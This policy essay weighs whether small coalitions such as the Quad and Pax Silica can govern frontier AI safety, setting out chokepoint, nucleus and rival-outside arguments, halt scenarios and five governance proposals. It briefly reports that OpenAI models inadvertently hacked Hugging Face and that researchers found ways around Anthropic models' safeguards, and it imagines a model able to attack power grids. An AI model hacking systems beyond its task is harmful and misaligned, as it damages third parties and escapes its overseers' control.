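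The revived Quad has survived a bungled vaccine programme, diplomatic rows and several elections in all four countries, according to the United States Studies Centre. In *China’s QUAD unease tied to South China Sea insecurities*, Deshpande (2026) argues from an Indian point of view that a strong Quad helps to contain Chinese expansion, and interprets Beijing's complaints before the Manila summit as a sign of vulnerability. Criticism from a rival is weak evidence of success, and much weaker than the historical pattern, because Beijing also called the group irrelevant when it was barely meeting.

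Fear of China gives coalition members good reason to find another source of gallium or guard a model's weights, but much less reason to let foreign inspectors into their own laboratories or to delay a model that a Chinese company might match in four months. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could ask more of its members partly because the Soviet Union was also a member.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the truce is set to expire on 10 January 2027. A lasting truce would weaken the fear that keeps the Quad and Pax Silica together and make it easier to turn the incident channel into a duty to report. If the truce collapses, the coalitions will probably become more active, and the channel may go unused, as the Geneva dialogue did after one meeting.

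## The arguments for and against relying on small coalitions

Rivalry with China helps hold the coalitions together, but it also limits what their members will promise. Supporters of leaving safety work to these groups argue that the members control scarce supplies and that a small group's rules may spread. Sceptics answer that most members have no frontier developer and that China is not a member.

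### The chokepoint argument

1. Nobody can build frontier AI without goods that only a few countries supply.
2. Those countries can agree to withhold the goods.
3. Buyers would accept safety duties rather than go without.

If all of this holds, a small group can set safety terms for frontier AI.

China may not depend on foreign suppliers forever. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using access to chips to enforce safety rules, but concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. Restricting exports also gives buyers a reason to develop alternatives. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Lithography machines are much harder to replace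 than chemicals, though, and Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The dependence will probably last for years, but governments will shorten it if they exploit it often.

Suppliers also hurt themselves by withholding goods. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development but calls using it to stop that development "economically suicidal". The Dutch and Japanese governments did accept losses in 2023, when they restricted sales of chip-making machines to China, so joint denial is possible. But Washington had pressed them to impose those restrictions, and nobody has tried joint denial against Washington. Leicht favours a narrower use of bottlenecks in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, which advises advanced economies other than the United States and China to build their policy around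 a bottleneck to secure a share of AI-driven growth and some bargaining strength.

Buyers with no alternative supplier would probably accept safety duties. Australia changed its criminal law to get easier access to American military technology. But the leading laboratories train their models mostly in the United States and need no export licence for the chips they use there. Defenders of the argument can reply that those chips come from Taiwanese factories, which use Dutch machines and Korean memory, so Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle set conditions for the United States. But none of the three belongs to the Quad, and all rely on American military support.

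### The nucleus argument

1. A few states can agree on rules sooner than many can.
2. Other states will later want to join.
3. The founders will write rules that later members can accept.

On this view, starting small is the fastest route to rules that cover most of the world. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want a global regime but suggest that a small set of actors might begin in parallel and could help the wider talks by serving as an "outside option". Suppose fifty states are negotiating and ten hold out for weak rules. The ten have little reason to compromise if the only alternative is no agreement, but they have more reason if eight other states are ready to go ahead and restrict chip sales to anyone who stays out.

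Small groups have been quick mainly when nothing was binding. AUKUS took almost three years to get from its founding to a working licence exemption, and the EU, with 27 members, took only a little longer to pass its AI Act. Small groups still have some advantage, because the EU already had a parliament and courts, which a new coalition of 27 states would lack. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis. A small coalition that had already drafted a text by then could offer it as soon as governments wanted one.

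States outside a small coalition may prefer not to join, as the fifth state does in Barrett's model. Supporters can point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew from seven members to 48. Pax Silica has grown quickly too, but its members commit to little by signing its declaration. The argument that a small coalition can be the nucleus of a larger one depends on states joining when membership is burdensome, and for that the founders have to offer something valuable or penalise those who refuse.

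Founders also tend to write rules that suit themselves, and a government that had no part in the drafting may reject them for that reason alone. The standard reply is that the founders can reopen the text as others join. The nuclear precedent gives only partial support, because the Soviet Union helped write the suppliers' guidelines from the start. It therefore supports starting with a small group that includes the main rival, which the Quad does not.

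### The missing-developers argument

1. Only Washington and Beijing can give orders to the leading developers.
2. A promise from a state without such a developer changes little.

If so, most coalition members add little to what Washington could do alone.

The usual answer to the claim about orders is that governments with a large market can set rules for the companies that sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Leicht doubts that the Act's reach will hold up in a real dispute, because a developer that finds a duty burdensome can enlist the US administration against it.

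American authority also has gaps. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the executive order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. In July, while the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases (reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published the framework behind it. Washington can clearly stop a model, but its partners cannot tell in advance which ones it will stop. A shared written rule would help them even if it gave Washington no new power.

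States without a frontier laboratory can still contribute tests, data centres, chip parts and reports of what goes wrong in use. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals, suggests that they could also act as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements. Neutral verifiers would be especially useful to the United States and China, since neither would readily admit the other's inspectors. Sceptics reply that this help matters only while the United States wants it. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an evaluator in Britain or Japan could test only models that are already publicly available.

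### The rival-outside argument

1. Holding back a dangerous model achieves little if Chinese developers release similar ones.
2. China will not accept limits from a group formed against it.
3. The group has no other way to bring China in.

The conclusion is that such a group cannot carry any commitment that needs China.

Coalition members can keep many commitments without China, such as guarding their own model weights, warning one another's utilities and reporting incidents. Even a pause of three to seven months, about how far Chinese open-weight models lag behind, is enough time to fix many software flaws. But a lasting limit on what anyone may build or release would still need China.

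China has accepted outsiders' rules before, on missile exports and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But those rules covered sales to third countries, not China's own weapons, so they offer little reason to expect China to limit its own AI laboratories at a rival coalition's request.

The United States also talks to China directly, and its partners could agree on a common position for it to take into those talks. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would be an obvious place to start. But the channel is bilateral, so partners would rely on the United States to raise their concerns while also bargaining over tariffs and minerals.

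### If Washington halts a model

Suppose CAISI finds that a model sold by a Californian company can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. The US government halts the model and asks Australia, India and Japan to do the same within a day.

For a closed model, an American order would be nearly sufficient on its own, because the company can cut off customers in any country. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. According to Mills, the legal tool behind the order was a Commerce Department letter that required export licences for the models, sent after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Although export law mainly governs foreign access, the company cut off its American customers too.

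The US government does not yet have clear power to shut down an AI model at home. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in July, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that could cause "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

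The three partners would have less to work with.

| Country | What it could do within days | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ban the model from government devices, as it did with China's DeepSeek in 2025; warn infrastructure operators | A general power to make private companies stop using a model |
| India | Order internet providers to block the service, using the power it used against TikTok in 2020 | A way to remove copies that people have already downloaded |
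| Japan | Investigate, and advise companies to stop, under the AI Promotion Act | Penalties for companies that ignore the advice |

These limits matter most when the model is open-weight. An American order would stop the developer from distributing new copies, but existing copies would keep running on machines in Sydney and Mumbai. The partners could ask their cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but only India has an obvious way to compel them, and even there a user with a private server could keep running it. The same problem arises if a Chinese developer publishes a model with similar abilities a few months later. Four governments together could make that model harder to find, but not unavailable.

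Matching the halt would also harm the partners. A Japanese bank that used the model to find flaws in its own software would lose it on the same day as the attackers, and an attacker who had already saved its results would lose less. Tokyo would want to see the evidence first. In the Toshiba affair, Japan took about a year to accept American claims about a Japanese company, and a halt has to happen much faster. The four governments could agree in advance which test result triggers a request and what evidence comes with it. Australia and Japan would also need a narrow emergency power over cloud hosts. Without those steps, a promise to match an American halt would be mostly symbolic.

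### If Washington abandons a commitment

Suppose the four members have agreed that no developer in their countries may release a frontier model until two members' institutes have tested it, and a later American president drops the rule. The other three could withhold several things in response.

Japan could restrict the chemicals and wafers that chip factories need. This would hurt the United States, whose AI companies depend on those factories, but it would also hurt Japanese suppliers, Taiwan and South Korea. Japan also relies on American forces for its defence. Australia could hold back minerals, but it is waiting for American submarines. India could block American AI services, but its own software companies use them. The US government knows this, so none of these threats would be very convincing.

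The partners could stop sending test results and incident reports to a government that breaks its commitments, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. However, a government that has just given up on testing will not much miss the other governments' results. The threat would work better on a government that still values the results but wants to stop doing its share of the work.

Japan could threaten to stop matching American controls on chip-making machines and sell more of them to China. The Netherlands, which is outside the Quad, could do the same. The threat is believable because carrying it out would benefit the country that made it, as with Nordhaus's tariff. But renewed sales would give China more computing power, which conflicts with the aim of defending a safety rule. Washington could also retaliate by claiming jurisdiction over the machines.

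There is no recorded case of partners withholding anything over an AI commitment. The closest case is the Biden administration's tier rule on chip sales, which the Trump administration planned to replace with a simpler framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Partners did not retaliate, but the rule was an American regulation, not a joint promise, and many of them were glad it was dropped.

Washington has continued to make rules alone. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, the day before the Quad summit. The rule restricts chip sales to data centres that third parties run in countries under arms embargoes, and it requires licences for five more countries. A government that writes a rule alone can change it without breaking a promise to anyone.

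The partners' most realistic option may be to continue without the United States. When Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in 2017, the other eleven members kept most of the text and brought it into force at the end of 2018, because trade among themselves was still worth having. If three countries kept a testing rule, it would still cover every model sold in their markets, but they would have to persuade American developers, without Washington's support, to hand over models before release.

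### Five proposals

Each of the main proposals tries to repair a particular weak point in these arguments.

O'Keefe's plan addresses the claim that buyers will accept safety duties in return for supplies. Its model is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home, under consistent standards aimed at catastrophic risks
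- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer members
- to keep outsiders from undercutting the first two, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and through protection of model weights

Experts from a central body would inspect members or evaluate their rules, members would review one another, and powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Sharing the benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join. The Quad and Pax Silica have mostly offered such benefits only in vague terms. The threat of losing hardware would not work on the United States, because nobody could cut it off from its own chips. O'Keefe expects members to want procedures that restrain the more powerful states and doubts that governments will regulate their own AI projects as strictly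 as private ones.

Trager and colleagues address the worry that countries will do better by staying out of a coalition. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would refuse imports of any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified one, and might also refuse to sell it chips. Suppose Japan is certified and a neighbour fails certification. Japan would have to block the neighbour's AI products to keep its own certificate. Enforcement normally requires governments to act together, but under this clause they would have to act together to avoid it.

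Certification would also partly answer the missing-developers argument, since a country with no laboratory can still close its market. But if the United States failed certification, certified countries would have to give up much of the software they use, which hardly any government would do. The plan also covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, so a certificate based on such laws would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

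A third group of proposals would give coalition members their own frontier developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 authors including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that "bridge powers" pool their computing power, researchers and data. Its short version, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, adds that the countries outside the United States and China have a majority of the world's top researchers. They have far less hardware. The Paris Peace Forum, which published the memo, puts the American share of AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Even if every country outside the United States and China contributed all its compute, the pool would be less than a seventh of the American total. That might still be enough for one good laboratory, because no single American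 company uses the whole American total.

Other writers on middle powers disagree about this aim. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, does not recommend that they build frontier models, since catching up looks very hard, and prefers factories, robots and chips as sources of leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. Liu wants small coalitions in which each member provides a different part of the supply chain, so that none can coerce the rest. Such coalitions would strengthen the claim that suppliers can act together. Leicht scorns the boldest version, a plan by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI for middle powers to force a halt to dangerous development, because any member could gain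 by defecting. A new frontier laboratory could help safety because its governments could order it to test its models, but it would also be one more developer to restrain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of AI beyond human level, argues that a coalition must include China. Its researchers' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states to prevent that development. The two would be the first members of its executive council, and each would gather its own evidence on whether the other was complying. The council could admit states with special leverage over AI, which might include the Netherlands or Taiwan, but the drafters want to keep it small so that it can react quickly. With rivals at its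 centre, this coalition would be much closer to Naím's original idea of minilateralism than the Quad is. The treaty would require far more than either government has offered, since their current talks cover incident warnings and military decisions, not limits on development.

Britain's proposal tries to bring in China and to avoid having a few friends write the rules alone. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham named the goal a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

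- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20's 21 members include China and all four Quad countries, so the forum fits the problem better than any coalition of friendly countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) agrees with the ambition but says Britain needs both the United States and China to take part.

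As written, the guardrails fall short of a credible commitment. No developer could show today that it meets the guardrail on control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The guardrail on incidents is the easiest to turn into a rule, since it needs only a definition, a deadline and an agency to receive the reports. The United States and China have already agreed to warn each other of incidents in some form, and the Compact could extend that duty to the rest of the G20.

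Britain's government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham can sign a compact once the other 20 members consent, but he will need an act of Parliament to enforce it on Google DeepMind in London.
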